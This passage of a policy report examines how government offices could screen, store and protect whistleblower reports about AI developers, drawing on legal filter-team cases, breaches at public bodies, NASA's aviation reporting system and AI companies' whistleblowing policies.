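American prosecutors use filter teams mainly to respect attorney-client privilege, which keeps confidential requests for legal advice, and the answers, from an opponent. Prosecutors can't forget the defence's plans once they have read them. In *How to Fix DOJ Privilege Teams*, Dincher (2023) explains that searches repeatedly sweep up messages that prosecutors may not read. In *The Seizure of Attorney-Client Communications*, Levine (2018) points out that agents now copy whole laptops and phones, so they find legal advice in ordinary employees' inboxes as well as in lawyers' offices.

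*Obtaining Evidence*, a chapter of the Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors, covers searches of lawyers who are themselves under investigation. A filter team of agents and lawyers with no part in the case reviews the seized documents. The team tells the investigators nothing until the lawyer in charge of it allows it to, and privileged documents go back to the lawyer who held them. Prosecutors can instead propose review by a judge or by a special master, a neutral person appointed by a court. Podgor and Metcalf (2023), in *The Fox Guarding the Henhouse*, find that the approach has varied across prominent cases and that the government has largely controlled it.

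The SEC applies the same idea to whistleblowers. According to Strauss and Grundfest's *Mutiny for a Bounty*, it sets up a filter team when it knows that a whistleblower's documents raise privilege issues. Little else about these teams is public. Strauss and Grundfest believe the SEC staffs them with a changing group of its own enforcement lawyers. They want the agency to publish its procedures and warn people not to send privileged material. The SEC also segregates and marks banks' reports of suspicious transactions, so it already separates some material for reasons other than privilege.

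### The Baltimore law firm

In June 2019, federal agents searched a law firm in Baltimore. They suspected one of its lawyers of obstructing an investigation into a client, who was suspected of helping drug dealers. According to *In re Search Warrant Issued June 13, 2019* (King, 2019), an opinion of the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit, the agents copied the lawyer's entire mailbox of about 52,000 emails. The firm searched it for the client's surname and found 116 matches. The other 99.8% included privileged messages about other clients, some of whom the same prosecutors' office was investigating.

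The filter team came from another branch of that office and included tax and drug agents. A magistrate judge had approved it before the search, after hearing only from the government. Under its original rules, the team could send anything it considered unprivileged straight to the prosecutors. It sorted the privileged or possibly privileged documents covered by the warrant into three groups: those it could not redact, those it could, and those to which an exception might apply. It would then try to reach agreement with the lawyer's counsel on the last two groups and take any dispute to court.

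The Fourth Circuit stopped the review and gave the job to the magistrate judge. King held that she had made three errors:

1. She had given a court's work to the executive branch, which had an interest in the result, and had let even non-lawyers judge what was privileged.
2. She had approved the team before she could know what the agents would take, and without hearing from the firm.
3. She had not weighed the principles that protect lawyers' dealings with their clients.

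The court also had recent evidence that filter teams make mistakes. About a year earlier, another team in Maryland had passed thousands of potentially privileged documents to prosecutors, who read some of them.

The decision does not ban filter teams. Judge Rushing, who agreed with the result, tied the decision to the "unique facts and circumstances" of the case. She noted that a lower court had by then changed the rules so that nothing could reach the prosecutors without the firm's consent or a court order, and that the majority had not said the revised rules took over a judge's role. According to For the Defense, a magazine for defence lawyers, a district court in a later case, *Vepuri*, agreed that only courts may decide what is privileged but still let a walled-off team hold the material.

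An agency could probably screen AI secrets itself under this ruling, because the Fourth Circuit relied on protections for legal advice that a training method or a run log does not have. But the conflict of interest would remain, because screeners who work alongside the investigators may want them to have the best evidence and may persuade themselves that a borderline page is harmless. Someone outside the investigating agency should therefore make the final decision on whether to release sensitive material. Agencies also should not rely on screening to make up for careless collection, since nobody would have had to screen the other 99.8% of the mailbox if the agents had not taken it.

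### A protocol for AI material

An office that receives reports about AI could adapt these rules as follows:

1. Quarantine: every attachment goes to a computer with no link to the investigators' network. Software hashes each file on arrival.
2. Identifying data: a screener makes a working copy and removes names, file histories and hidden markers. The office keeps the reporter's identity in a separate store.
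3. Sorting: two screeners, who cannot see each other's decisions, mark each item as harmless or assign it to a category in the table below.
4. Release: investigators receive the harmless items and cleaned versions of the rest.
5. Storage: the originals go into an encrypted store that two people must open together, until the office returns or destroys them.
6. Log: the team records who made each decision, when and why, without describing the secret itself.

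| Category | Who judges it | What investigators receive |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged | A lawyer outside the investigation, or a judge if there is a dispute | Nothing, unless the client agrees or a judge allows it |
| Trade secret | An engineer with no ties to a competitor | What the method does, without how it works |
| Hazardous | A specialist in the weapon or attack concerned | Scores, dates and names of models, without questions and answers |
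| Classified | A screener with the right clearance | The item itself, but only if they are cleared and need it |
| Weights or code | Software first, using file size and format | The name and version of the model |

Removing identifying data before a report reaches investigators keeps them from disclosing it by accident. In a case that began in December 2012, SEC staff accidentally gave the other side 11 privileged emails, one of which forwarded a whistleblower's complaint, according to Mondaq's *SEC Inadvertently Produces Whistleblower Complaint but Then Obtains Protective Relief*. The risk may grow because the SEC now tells its staff to be more open with companies about its investigative files, although the law firm Quinn Emanuel notes that this openness excludes material that involves whistleblower information.

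Suppose the evaluator in Case A sends the message thread and the whole run log. The screeners extract the run number, date and score from the log and seal the questions and answers. The thread is harder to screen if one of its members is a company lawyer. A lawyer's presence at a meeting does not by itself make the discussion privileged. The SEC's staff ask, among other things, whether a message was mainly about business, and a manager's request for a lower score probably meets that test. If the manager also asked the lawyer whether publishing that score would be legal, the screeners should hold that message back and let a judge decide whether an exception for fraud applies.

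Returning the originals is riskier here than in a search of a law firm, because the developer would learn that somebody had copied them. The office could keep them sealed until the case ends and then destroy them. It needs a firm deadline for doing so, because agencies may be reluctant to give up documents. In a 2021 case that Strauss and Grundfest describe, the government kept copies of documents that its filter team had found privileged, in case a later team disagreed. A federal appeals court said that such a team "serves no practical effect" if the government will neither return nor destroy the copies.

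### If someone sends the weights

Nobody in the office should run or copy the file. Staff should disconnect the machine that holds it and lock the drive in a safe that two people must open together. They should also ask the reporter to stop sending material and to say where any other copies are, because a forgotten copy on a laptop or in an online account may be more dangerous than the one in the safe.

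The developer needs to know about the copy so that it can look for others and fix the weakness that let the file out, but telling it will also start a search for the reporter. A judge could decide when to tell it. If a stranger may have obtained the file, the office should warn the developer at once. Otherwise, the office could recover the other copies first. The warning should identify the model but leave out how and when the file arrived.

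Investigators can test a model at the company, so the office should normally destroy its copy in front of a witness. In Case B, the office should first confirm that the developer still has the version with the suspected hidden behaviour. If the developer has deleted that version, the drive in the safe may be the only evidence left, and a judge should decide what happens to it.

### How much a second screener helps

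Suppose a reporter sends 200 documents, of which 20 are sensitive, and a screener misses 10% of the sensitive ones. On average, 2 get through (20 × 0.1). If a second screener also misses 10%, and the two make their mistakes independently, the average falls to 0.2 (20 × 0.1 × 0.1), or one document in every five batches. The chance that at least one sensitive document gets through falls from 88% to 18%. These miss rates are illustrative.

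Screeners' mistakes are rarely independent. Two people with the same training and search terms will tend to overlook the same page, and two colleagues of the investigators may share a narrow view of what deserves protection. Suppose 20 documents should be withheld, and one describes a training method in such ordinary words that neither of two screeners notices it. Each screener independently misses one of the other 19 on average. One screener would let through 2 documents on average, and two would let through about 1.05, because the second catches nearly all of the first's other mistakes but also misses the training method. A technical fault can expose documents no matter how many screeners review them. Strauss and Grundfest mention that badly configured databases gave SEC enforcement staff access to memoranda meant to be kept from them.

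The office can reduce the chance that two reviewers make the same mistakes by pairing an engineer with a weapons specialist and giving them different search methods. It can also measure their error rates by hiding a few made-up secrets in each batch and counting how many they catch.

A second screener also holds back more harmless documents. If each screener wrongly blocks 5% of the 180 harmless ones, and either can block a document alone, investigators lose about 18 instead of 9. One of the blocked documents may contain the proof, so investigators should be able to describe what they are looking for and ask the team to check again.

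### The costs of screening

Every screener is one more person who knows the secret. If 12 investigators would otherwise read everything, a team of three screeners reduces the number of people who see the sensitive parts from 12 to 3. With only two investigators, the same team would raise that number from 2 to 3, and it would be safer to let one vetted expert both screen and investigate. The office can also show each screener only the files that need their skill.

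Some secrets are hard to recognise. A lawyer can usually identify legal advice from who wrote to whom, but anyone except an expert in training models might mistake the method in Case C for routine engineering talk. The team can therefore release only items on a short list, such as scores, dates, model names and approvals, and hold back every technical account of training until an expert has read it. This delays some harmless material, but the screener no longer has to spot the secret.

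The developer knows its own secrets best, and courts sometimes rely on that kind of knowledge. In 2021 another federal appeals court approved a protocol that let those claiming privilege review the documents first, according to Strauss and Grundfest. In an AI case, showing the developer the documents would reveal that somebody had copied them, and perhaps who. In Baltimore, the government similarly argued that sharing its search terms with the firm would reveal what investigators were looking for and might help the lawyer obstruct the investigation. An AI office can avoid this problem by using the reporter's documents only to decide which records to demand from the developer, and by making the demand broad enough to hide the tip. The developer can then mark the secrets in the records it hands over.

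Outside screeners would reduce the conflict of interest that worried the Fourth Circuit. After hearing from lawyers for Michael Cohen, a New York lawyer, and for his main client, a judge appointed a special master to review material that agents had seized from Cohen. *Who Should Guard the Attorney-client Privilege When Documents Are Seized* describes a state law that requires a special master to search a law office and do the first privilege review. Lawmakers could require one for AI material too. But a confidential report usually arrives when there is no court case in which a judge could appoint a special master, and the developer can't argue its side without learning of the report. Lawmakers could let the office apply to a judge in private and have an independent lawyer argue for the developer's interests. Most special masters would also need a technical adviser to recognise an AI secret,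 so another person would learn it.

Screening also takes time. At five minutes per document, each screener would need about 17 hours, or roughly two working days, to review 200 documents. In Baltimore, the government complained that the magistrate judge's review would delay its investigations. King was not persuaded, partly because the government had chosen a method likely to be challenged. Delay matters more if a dangerous model is about to go on sale.

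An emergency path would let the intake officer pass on a warning in words immediately while the documents stay in quarantine. In Case A, the officer could tell investigators about the changed score the same day, leaving out anything that pointed to the evaluator. If a document had to go out early, two people should approve its release, record the reason and have someone outside the agency review the decision within a day. The Justice Department has a similar exception for searches of lawyers' premises. Prosecutors normally must consult its headquarters before asking a court for a warrant, but in an emergency they can apply first and notify headquarters as soon as possible afterwards.

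## Leaks from the bodies that receive reports

A filter team decides which officials may read a sensitive document, but the document stays on the office's computers either way. Bullock and Arnold expect a designated government office to minimise the risk of trade secrets reaching competitors. That depends on how well public bodies protect what people send them, and intruders have accessed confidential material at several of these bodies over the past decade.

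### Six routes out

Material can leave a public body in six ways. An intruder can steal it, or an official can leak it. A rival company or a journalist can request it under a public-records law. The body may have to give it to an opponent in a lawsuit, or may choose to share it with another agency. Officials who take jobs in industry also take what they remember.

Officials sometimes leak for the same reasons as employees. Natalie Edwards was a senior adviser at FinCEN, the US Treasury unit that collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions. She passed many of those reports to a BuzzFeed News journalist and considered herself a whistleblower. A judge sentenced her to six months in prison in 2021. An official who believes that an AI office is burying a report may also see leaking it as whistleblowing, and would have access to its attachments.

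The law restricts the other routes, but leaks can still happen. The US Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold trade secrets and the identities of confidential sources in law enforcement records, but an agency can misjudge what qualifies or release a page by mistake. The SEC must keep a whistleblower's identity confidential unless it has to disclose that identity to a defendant in a public proceeding. The Trade Secrets Act punishes federal employees for disclosing companies' secrets, but it may not cover former officials because it describes the offender as someone who holds office. The developer could still sue a former official if it found out about the disclosure.

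### Break-ins at five public bodies

Listed companies file reports with the SEC through a system called EDGAR. Companies could send a test filing first to check that EDGAR would process it, and some put their real, unpublished results in the test. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Ukrainian Nationals Indicted in Computer Hacking and Securities Fraud Scheme*, hackers copied thousands of test filings to a server in Lithuania between May and October 2016. They took one of them six minutes after it was uploaded. In the half hour between the upload and the company's announcement of its results, an accomplice bought about $2.4 million of its shares, then sold them over the next day for a profit of more than $270,000. The SEC (2019) alleged that traders had used stolen filings ahead of at least 157 earnings announcements and made at least $4.1 million.

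The SEC disclosed the intrusion in September 2017. Piwowar (2017), one of its commissioners, wrote in *Statement on Cybersecurity* that he had only recently heard of it. In his first statement, quoted by Law360, the chairman said the SEC believed the intruders had not obtained personal information. The Hedge Fund Journal reported that investigators later found the names, birth dates and social security numbers of two people in a stolen filing. A reporter whose details are in a breached system therefore can't rely on an early reassurance. The companies could have avoided their losses by testing EDGAR with made-up figures, since the SEC did not need the real ones yet.

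In late 2020, thieves broke into the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the European Union and held data on the first COVID-19 vaccines. Pfizer and BioNTech confirmed that the intruders had reached documents from their regulatory submission, according to ITPro's *Hackers accessed vaccine documents in EMA cyber attack*. The attack lasted about two weeks, according to Medical Xpress' *Cyberattack 'won't affect vaccine delivery timeline'* (2020). EMA traced the breach to a single IT application.

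In January 2021 some of the documents appeared online, along with internal emails about how the agency was evaluating the vaccines. EMA found that individual emails were authentic, but that the perpetrators had combined messages from different users and added titles in a way that could undermine trust in vaccines. Someone who stole a report about an AI model could similarly edit it to exaggerate the danger or make the reporter look dishonest. If the office had hashed the report on arrival, it could show an independent expert that the online version differed from the one it received. The public would still have to trust the expert, unless the office published the original.

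According to CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification*, an intruder had access from 23 to 26 January 2024 to a tool run by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises the rest of the US government on such attacks. The intruder got in through a device made by Ivanti, a software company. The tool held chemical plants' reports on what dangerous chemicals they had and how they protected them, along with personal details of people the plants had submitted for terrorism checks. CISA found no evidence that the intruder took any data. It had encrypted everything in the tool and kept the keys out of reach of anyone with the intruder's kind of access.

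CISA (2024) wrote to the plants on 20 June, nearly five months after detecting the intrusion. It had no authority to collect contact details for the people the plants had submitted for checks, so it had to ask the plants to notify them. An AI office that never learns a reporter's name would have the same difficulty. It could leave a warning in the secure inbox it uses for anonymous follow-up questions, but the reporter would have to log in to see it.

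The break-in at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises American national banks, lasted much longer. Citing a draft letter to Congress, Fortune (2025) reported that the intruders had access to about 150,000 emails for roughly 21 months, from May 2023 until the OCC ousted them early in 2025. They used a service account, a login meant for software, with administrator powers. In a letter to bank chief executives, the OCC (2025) said Microsoft had alerted it to the account's odd behaviour. The intruders read messages and attachments containing information that banks had supplied for supervision.

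Two months after the alert, the OCC was still working out what the emails contained. It offered to tell banks which email domains appeared in them, so that each bank could check what it had sent. As a precaution, it also ordered a review of its two dedicated systems for exchanging files with banks. A secure intake system offers little protection if officials then email the attachments to each other, which staff at an AI office would be tempted to do whenever they wanted a colleague's opinion.

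Breaches can also make companies less willing to cooperate. JPMorgan Chase and BNY Mellon stopped sharing information electronically with the OCC for a time, according to American Banker's *OCC unsure if hacked bank data was sold on dark web*. A frontier developer could cite a similar breach when resisting a request for test results, and the objection would have some merit.

The federal courts have disclosed much less about the attacks on their filing system. In U.S. Courts' *Cybersecurity Measures Strengthened in Light of Attacks on Judiciary’s Case Management System* (2025), the judiciary acknowledged "escalated cyberattacks of a sophisticated and persistent nature" and promised tighter controls on sealed filings. It did not say how long the intrusion lasted or list what had leaked. Bloomberg Government's *Federal Courts Said to Suffer Hack Similar to Earlier Breach* cites a person familiar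 with the breach who linked it to weaknesses behind an intrusion in 2020. If that is right, the courts had not fully repaired the system in five years.

This matters to AI employees because the 2016 trade secret immunity lets someone who sues over retaliation use a secret in court if they file it under seal. A seal restricts who may read the filing but doesn't protect it from hackers. Bloomberg Government's *Foreign Hackers Said to Access Sealed National Security Cases* reports that at least 14 courts changed their procedures in 2025, and that the Southern District of Florida ordered lawyers to file sealed criminal documents on paper. Paper filing would also suit the few AI documents a judge has to read. The judge could read hazardous test results in a reading room at the company, so that the court never holds a copy.

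### Breaches in 2026 at bodies that oversee AI

Attackers breached the European Commission, which contains the AI Office, in March 2026. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, concluded that they got in through a compromised version of Trivy, a program that checks software for security flaws. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), they stole the login keys to a Commission cloud account on 19 March, and the Commission's monitoring issued an alert five days later. The attackers took about 340 gigabytes of data, including names, email addresses and the contents of emails. A criminal group published the data on 28 March.

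The cloud account supported the Commission's public websites. A spokesman said the attack had not affected the Commission's internal systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *European Commission’s Data Stolen in Hack on AWS Account* (2026), so there is little reason to think that the thieves obtained reports sent to the AI Office. The breach is still relevant to the office's security because the attackers got in through a security tool that careful organisations use.

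Attackers also reached the Dutch data protection authority, which coordinates the supervision of algorithms in the Netherlands. The Dutch government (2026) told parliament on 6 February that someone had exploited a flaw in another Ivanti product, which manages staff phones and other mobile devices. Paganini (2026) reports in *Dutch agencies hit by Ivanti EPMM exploit exposing employee contact data* that the attack exposed employees' contact details. An impostor could use these details to pose as the official handling a case and ask the reporter for more documents. Officials should therefore ask for further evidence only through the secure inbox, and tell reporters at the outset to ignore requests that come any other way.

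### When the reporter's name gets out

A leaked secret harms the developer and possibly the public, while a leaked name mainly harms the reporter, and either can leak without the other. In 2012 the Wall Street Journal reported that an SEC lawyer had exposed a whistleblower while investigating Pipeline Trading Systems, a share-trading firm. The lawyer showed an executive a notebook during questioning, and the executive recognised the handwriting of the former employee who had reported the firm. Encryption would not have prevented this, because the lawyer was entitled to see the notebook and chose to show it to the executive.

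Investigators can avoid that mistake by using only documents obtained from the company when they question witnesses. In Case A, the investigator would show the manager the company's copy of the message thread, not the evaluator's, and would mix in questions about other messages.

A single break-in can expose many names. The Defender Services Office (2025), which supports federal defence lawyers, relayed a press report that the court breach may have revealed the identities of confidential informants in several districts. The judiciary's own statement did not mention informants. If the report is true, those people are in danger, and changing passwords will not protect them. An employee whose name leaks is unlikely to be in physical danger, but could lose their career because the industry has only a handful of frontier developers.

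### How copies and time add up

A simple formula shows how the risk of a leak grows. Suppose that *n* holders each keep a copy of a document for *t* years, and that each has a chance *p* of leaking it in any one year. One holder keeps it safe for a year with probability 1 − p, and for *t* years with probability (1 − p)ᵗ. If the holders fail independently of each other, the chance that all of them keep it safe is (1 − p)ⁿᵗ. The chance of at least one leak is therefore:

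P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿᵗ

With six holders, three years and a yearly risk of 1%, P is 1 − 0.99¹⁸, or about 17%. With two holders and six months, the exponent is 1 and P is 1%. Reducing only the number of holders to two would lower P from 17% to about 6%, and reducing only the time to six months would lower it to about 3%.

These inputs are invented, and nobody has good figures for *p*. Changing them would affect the totals more than the comparison. If the yearly risk were 5%, the long-held document would have a 60% chance of leaking and the other a 5% chance.

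The assumption that copies leak independently is also doubtful. American Banker, citing Bloomberg, reported that intruders at the OCC used one account to reach the email of more than a hundred officials. Six copies on one email system may all leak in the same break-in, so they are closer to one holder than to six. For one holder, the formula gives about a 3% chance of a leak over three years, although a system full of officials' email probably attracts more attackers than a single copy. Copies at six separate agencies fit the formula better, unless the agencies all use the same flawed software.

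### Holding less, and holding it apart

An office can reduce the damage from every route by keeping a short record that identifies the evidence instead of storing the documents. After inspecting the evidence in Case A, it could keep the run number, the two scores and the name of the manager who asked for the change. Anyone who stole that file would learn that the model was dangerous, but would get none of its answers about weapons. This also protects against thieves who act quickly, like those who watched EDGAR, because nobody sends the documents to the office.

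The office can keep names apart from reports by filing each report under a random case number and recording the matching name in a second system. The two systems need different administrators as well as different passwords, because at the OCC a single account with administrator powers gave access to many mailboxes. Only the one or two officials who contact the reporter need access to the second system. The drawback in urgent cases is that an investigator with a question has to wait for one of those officials.

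Deleting material on a schedule keeps it from anyone who breaks in after the deletion. At the time of the break-in, the CISA tool still held details of people submitted for checks as far back as December 2015, although Congress had let the chemical-security programme lapse six months earlier. Deletion would have helped much less at the OCC, where the intruders could read new messages for nearly two years. It also fails if copies survive in backups or officials' inboxes, so the schedule has to cover those too.

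Article 78 of the EU AI Act already requires some of this. The Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act must protect confidential business information, including source code. They may request only data that is strictly necessary for their work, must have adequate cybersecurity, and must delete the data as soon as they no longer need it for its original purpose. The article sets no fixed deadline for deletion. Its limit on what officials may request also does not stop an employee from attaching far more to a report. The Commission and member states may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to keep it confidential, which increases the number of organizations that hold it.

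California's SB 53 protects reports mainly by exempting them from public-records requests. The exemption covers employees' reports, developers' reports of critical safety incidents, and developers' summaries of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. But the attorney general may send an employee's report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after strongly considering risks such as the loss of trade secrets. A copy sent to a federal agency falls under the federal records law, which has its own exemptions. SB 53 sets no deletion date for reports and no security standard for the officials who hold them.

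Exempting reports from public-records requests can also keep journalists from finding out whether an office acts on warnings, so an office could use the exemption to hide years of neglect. Lawmakers can limit the exemption to the contents of reports and the identities of the people who made them, and require the office to publish how many reports it received, how long it took to handle each one and how many led to an inspection. If there are few reports, even these figures could identify a company, so the office might have to publish them yearly and combine the smallest groups.

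### When deletion destroys the reporter's evidence

An employee may need the report long after the office has finished with it. Under section 4712, which covers the employee in Case D, a contractor's staff have three years to complain of retaliation. If the office deleted everything after six months and the developer dismissed the employee a year later, the employee might be unable to prove that the report came before the dismissal. The developer could then claim that the employee invented the safety concern after losing the job.

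The office can prevent this without keeping the sensitive attachments:

1. When the report arrives, the office hashes its text together with a random salt. It sends the reporter the salt and a signed receipt that shows the date, the case number and the hash.
2. The reporter keeps the text, which contains a description and pointers but no sensitive asset.
3. Before deleting anything, the office tells the reporter and allows time to object.
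4. The office destroys the attachments but keeps a one-page record of the date, the subject, the outcome and when it first contacted the company.

If the employee later sues, a court can check the text against the receipt. A match proves what the employee reported and when, but not that the developer knew about the report, which the employee would usually also have to show. The date the office first contacted the developer helps show this, as do the developer's own messages if it had a duty to keep them.

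The office should keep some attachments past their scheduled deletion, such as a copy of a record that the developer has since destroyed. It should also suspend deletion as soon as someone files a retaliation complaint. American federal agencies may destroy records only under schedules that the National Archives has approved. A new federal AI office would need to get its schedule approved before the first report arrived, or it would have to keep every attachment until then.

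The receipt could expose the reporter if the employer found it, so a work laptop is the wrong place to keep it. A lawyer can hold the receipt, the salt and the text under the same duty of confidentiality that covers the client's other papers.

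## Ombudspersons and independent advisers

A lawyer can keep an employee's papers safe, but few lawyers can tell whether a strange test result is dangerous. An employee who isn't sure may want to talk to someone before deciding whether to report it. If that person can judge the concern from a conversation or look at the evidence where it is, the employee has less reason to copy files.

An ombudsperson is an independent person who hears concerns in confidence and helps resolve them or refer them to others. Many universities, companies and public agencies employ one. By the profession's usual standards, an ombudsperson doesn't take sides, conducts no formal investigations and keeps no permanent record of who came to them. They may break a confidence if someone faces an imminent risk of serious harm. The older kind of ombudsman, which Sweden's parliament created in 1809, is a public official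 who can demand documents from government bodies, but nobody has given an ombudsperson that power over AI developers.

### Six roles that are easy to confuse

| Role | Whom it serves | What it may keep confidential | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ombudsperson | Neither side | The visitor's name and story, unless someone is in imminent danger or a court orders disclosure | Nothing |
| Hotline | The company that runs it or pays a contractor to | The caller's name, if the call is anonymous, but the story goes to the company | Nothing |
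| Company lawyer | The company | What the employee said, for as long as the company wishes | Staff cooperation, on the company's behalf |
| Reporter's own lawyer | The reporter | Nearly everything, with narrow exceptions such as preventing a death | Documents from the company, once there is a lawsuit |
| Auditor | Whoever a contract or law says it reports to | Trade secrets, but usually not its findings | Nothing by itself, though it can refuse to approve the company's work |
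| Board committee | The company as a whole | Its own discussions, unless the law requires disclosure | Managers and their records |

Employees are most often mistaken about the company lawyer, who may be friendly and sincerely worried about the danger. But the National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group quoted in AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), warns that company lawyers "are required to act in the best interest of the company".

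An ombudsperson's promise of confidentiality is also weaker than a lawyer's. In 1997 the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit refused to let McDonnell Douglas, an aircraft maker, keep conversations with its ombudsman out of a lawsuit. Other courts have been more willing to protect such conversations, but an employee can't be sure in advance that theirs will be protected.

Talking to an ombudsperson usually doesn't count as telling the company. This gives the employee time to think, but the company may have no duty to preserve evidence, and the employee may have no legal protection yet. Some American protections require more than an internal report. AIWI notes that under a Supreme Court ruling, the Dodd-Frank Act's retaliation rules, which cover reports to the SEC, don't protect people who report only inside their company. An ombudsperson should explain these limits at the first meeting.

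### How NASA collects pilots' mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but nobody warned TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American pilots, then set up a programme to collect reports of such near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to an agency that could suspend them. So in 1976 the FAA arranged for NASA, which has no power over pilots, to receive the reports instead. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) works as follows:

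1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or cabin crew member sends NASA a report with their name and contact details.
2. Staff check whether it describes an accident or a crime. They send those reports to the authorities with the name still attached.
3. Experienced pilots and controllers read the other reports for urgent hazards, and may phone the reporter with questions.
4. NASA returns the part of the form that carries the reporter's name, stamped with the date, and keeps no copy of it.
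5. Staff remove or blur details that could identify the reporter, such as the date and the airline.
6. NASA adds reports to a public database, prints lessons in a monthly newsletter and alerts whoever can fix an urgent hazard.

The returned slip can save the reporter from a penalty. The FAA may still record a violation it discovers some other way, but it will not fine the person or suspend their licence if they reported to NASA within ten days. The violation must have been inadvertent and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must also have found no other violation by that person in the previous five years. It also may not use the report itself as evidence against anyone, except in cases of accidents and crimes.

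NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports in a normal year and has received more than two million since 1976. It says it has never exposed a reporter's identity. The volume of reports is good evidence that people will confide in a body that can't punish them. But the reports can't be used to measure how common each hazard is, because people choose what to report, and the relief from penalties encourages them to report violations in particular. NASA also doesn't investigate whether a report is true and can't make anyone act on an alert.

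### What would work in a small industry

A report about frontier AI is easier to trace to its author than one about aviation, because it could refer to far fewer events. American controllers handle about 44,000 flights a day, so a report that an airliner descended too early one March could refer to any of more than 1.3 million flights. Suppose six AI developers each release one major model a quarter, and five people at each company test whether it can help with biological weapons. A report that mentions the quarter and the type of test could come from any of 30 people, but the developer concerned can rule out the other companies' staff, which leaves five.

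In Case A, removing details would help even less. NASA's method hides a reporter's identity from strangers much better than from the person they are reporting. The manager who asked for a lower score would recognise the story from one sentence, because few people have had a biological weapons score changed.

The relief from penalties also suits AI employees poorly. Pilots mostly report their own mistakes, and the FAA can promise leniency because it is the body that would punish them. The evaluator in Case A is reporting someone else's conduct and fears the employer, which has promised nothing. NASA's similar system for railways comes closer to what an AI employee needs, because railways that join it agree not to discipline employees who report certain close calls. AI developers could sign a similar agreement with a neutral body.

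Such a body would be most useful for near misses in which nobody has hidden anything. An engineer who notices a gap in a test environment's defences could tell the body, which would ask every developer to check for the same gap. Such a warning could have helped AI companies before an OpenAI model reached Hugging Face through an unknown vulnerability, just as United's warning might have helped TWA. The body would have to send warnings privately, since a public database of security gaps would help attackers.

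It could also publish advice without describing the incident behind it. After hearing from the evaluator in Case A, it might recommend that every developer compare published scores with the original logs. If it issued several recommendations at fixed times each year, the manager would have little reason to connect this one to a visit from the evaluator. The advice would protect future users, but nobody would have checked the false score.

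### Reporting channels at AI companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the newest broad comparison of companies' reporting channels. It covers nine developers and evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, rated the developers' whistleblowing policies on 29 items, scoring each from 0 to 10. It gave no credit where it found no information.

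| Company | What the public can read | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A policy on reporting breaches of its safety framework | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | A general policy on raising concerns | 5.4 |
| Meta | A code of conduct and a harassment policy | 4.7 |
| xAI | A statement that employees may take imminent threats to government agencies | 1.0 |
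| Alibaba Cloud | A code of ethics | 0.5 |
| Mistral | A statement that it has a policy and an anonymous channel | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek and Z.ai | No policy that the institute could find | 0 |

These scores are based on documents and companies' own survey answers. Google scored almost as well as Anthropic, largely because of what it told the institute. The institute gave Google only 2 out of 10 for how easily employees and others can find the policy. Meta's score also looks better than its conduct, because the company has been enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who faces a $50,000 fine for each breach.

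At least one score seems to be wrong. The institute gave OpenAI 0 for anonymous two-way contact, but under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), staff can write anonymously through its Integrity Line, and the company can reply without learning who they are. OpenAI opened the line in April 2024.

AIWI's *AI Companies*, a scorecard covering six developers, counts only OpenAI's policy as public. The disagreement over Anthropic arises because, as AIWI explains, its published policy covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that a separate internal policy covers breaches of the law and of its other rules. In February 2026, Anthropic also gave employees a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. This is close to part of an ombudsperson's job, although the person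 who answers works for the company.

The institute gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta full marks for an "ombudsperson channel", its term for a reporting line run by an outside contractor, which this report calls a hotline. The institute also asked companies who may receive reports under their policies. "Ombudsperson" was one of the options, but no company chose it in the answers the institute published. Frontier developers therefore appear to have several hotlines but no ombudspersons.

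How a company handles a report depends heavily on how it classifies it. Under OpenAI's policy, a report of misconduct goes to an investigation team, and the company aims to acknowledge it within two business days and give an update within 30. The Compliance team and experts on the subject review an "AI safety concern", but OpenAI explicitly does not consider this a formal investigation. The reviewers consider whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. The matter may end there, or go to senior leaders or a board committee.

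If Case A happened at a company with these rules, the changed score should count as misconduct, since it was probably an intentional breach of safety policy. Case B would get the review, which isn't unreasonable for a suspicion that may be mistaken, but the engineer would have no investigator to find out whether the hidden behaviour exists.

OpenAI also counts taking its documents outside its computer systems as theft, unless the law protects doing so. Someone who describes a concern to Compliance and leaves the files in place avoids that charge.

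AIWI gave OpenAI feedback on an earlier three-page policy and judged that the new 13-page version at least partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations. OpenAI said it had already begun the revision. AIWI still found no right of appeal, and could not tell how independent the Compliance team is from lawyers and executives. Meta's planned channel raises a similar doubt because, according to the company's survey answers, every report under its new AI safety procedure will eventually go to its internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, any of whom could be the subject of a report. SB 53's rule against briefing accused executives would not help if the accused executive had already seen the complaint.

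Some employees don't trust these channels enough to ask how they work. In an anonymous survey that AIWI quotes, one wrote that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly", and another expected subtle consequences rather than dismissal. A former insider told AIWI that managers would automatically learn who had taken training on internal whistleblowing. AIWI does not say how many people answered the survey, so the quotations may not be typical.

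Internal channels seem to help companies in other industries. AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American firms. Firms with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines, but better-run firms may attract more reports, so the channels may not have caused the difference. Nobody can repeat the study for AI because none of the six developers on AIWI's scorecard publishes outcomes. By contrast, just over half of the 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study published statistics on their cases.

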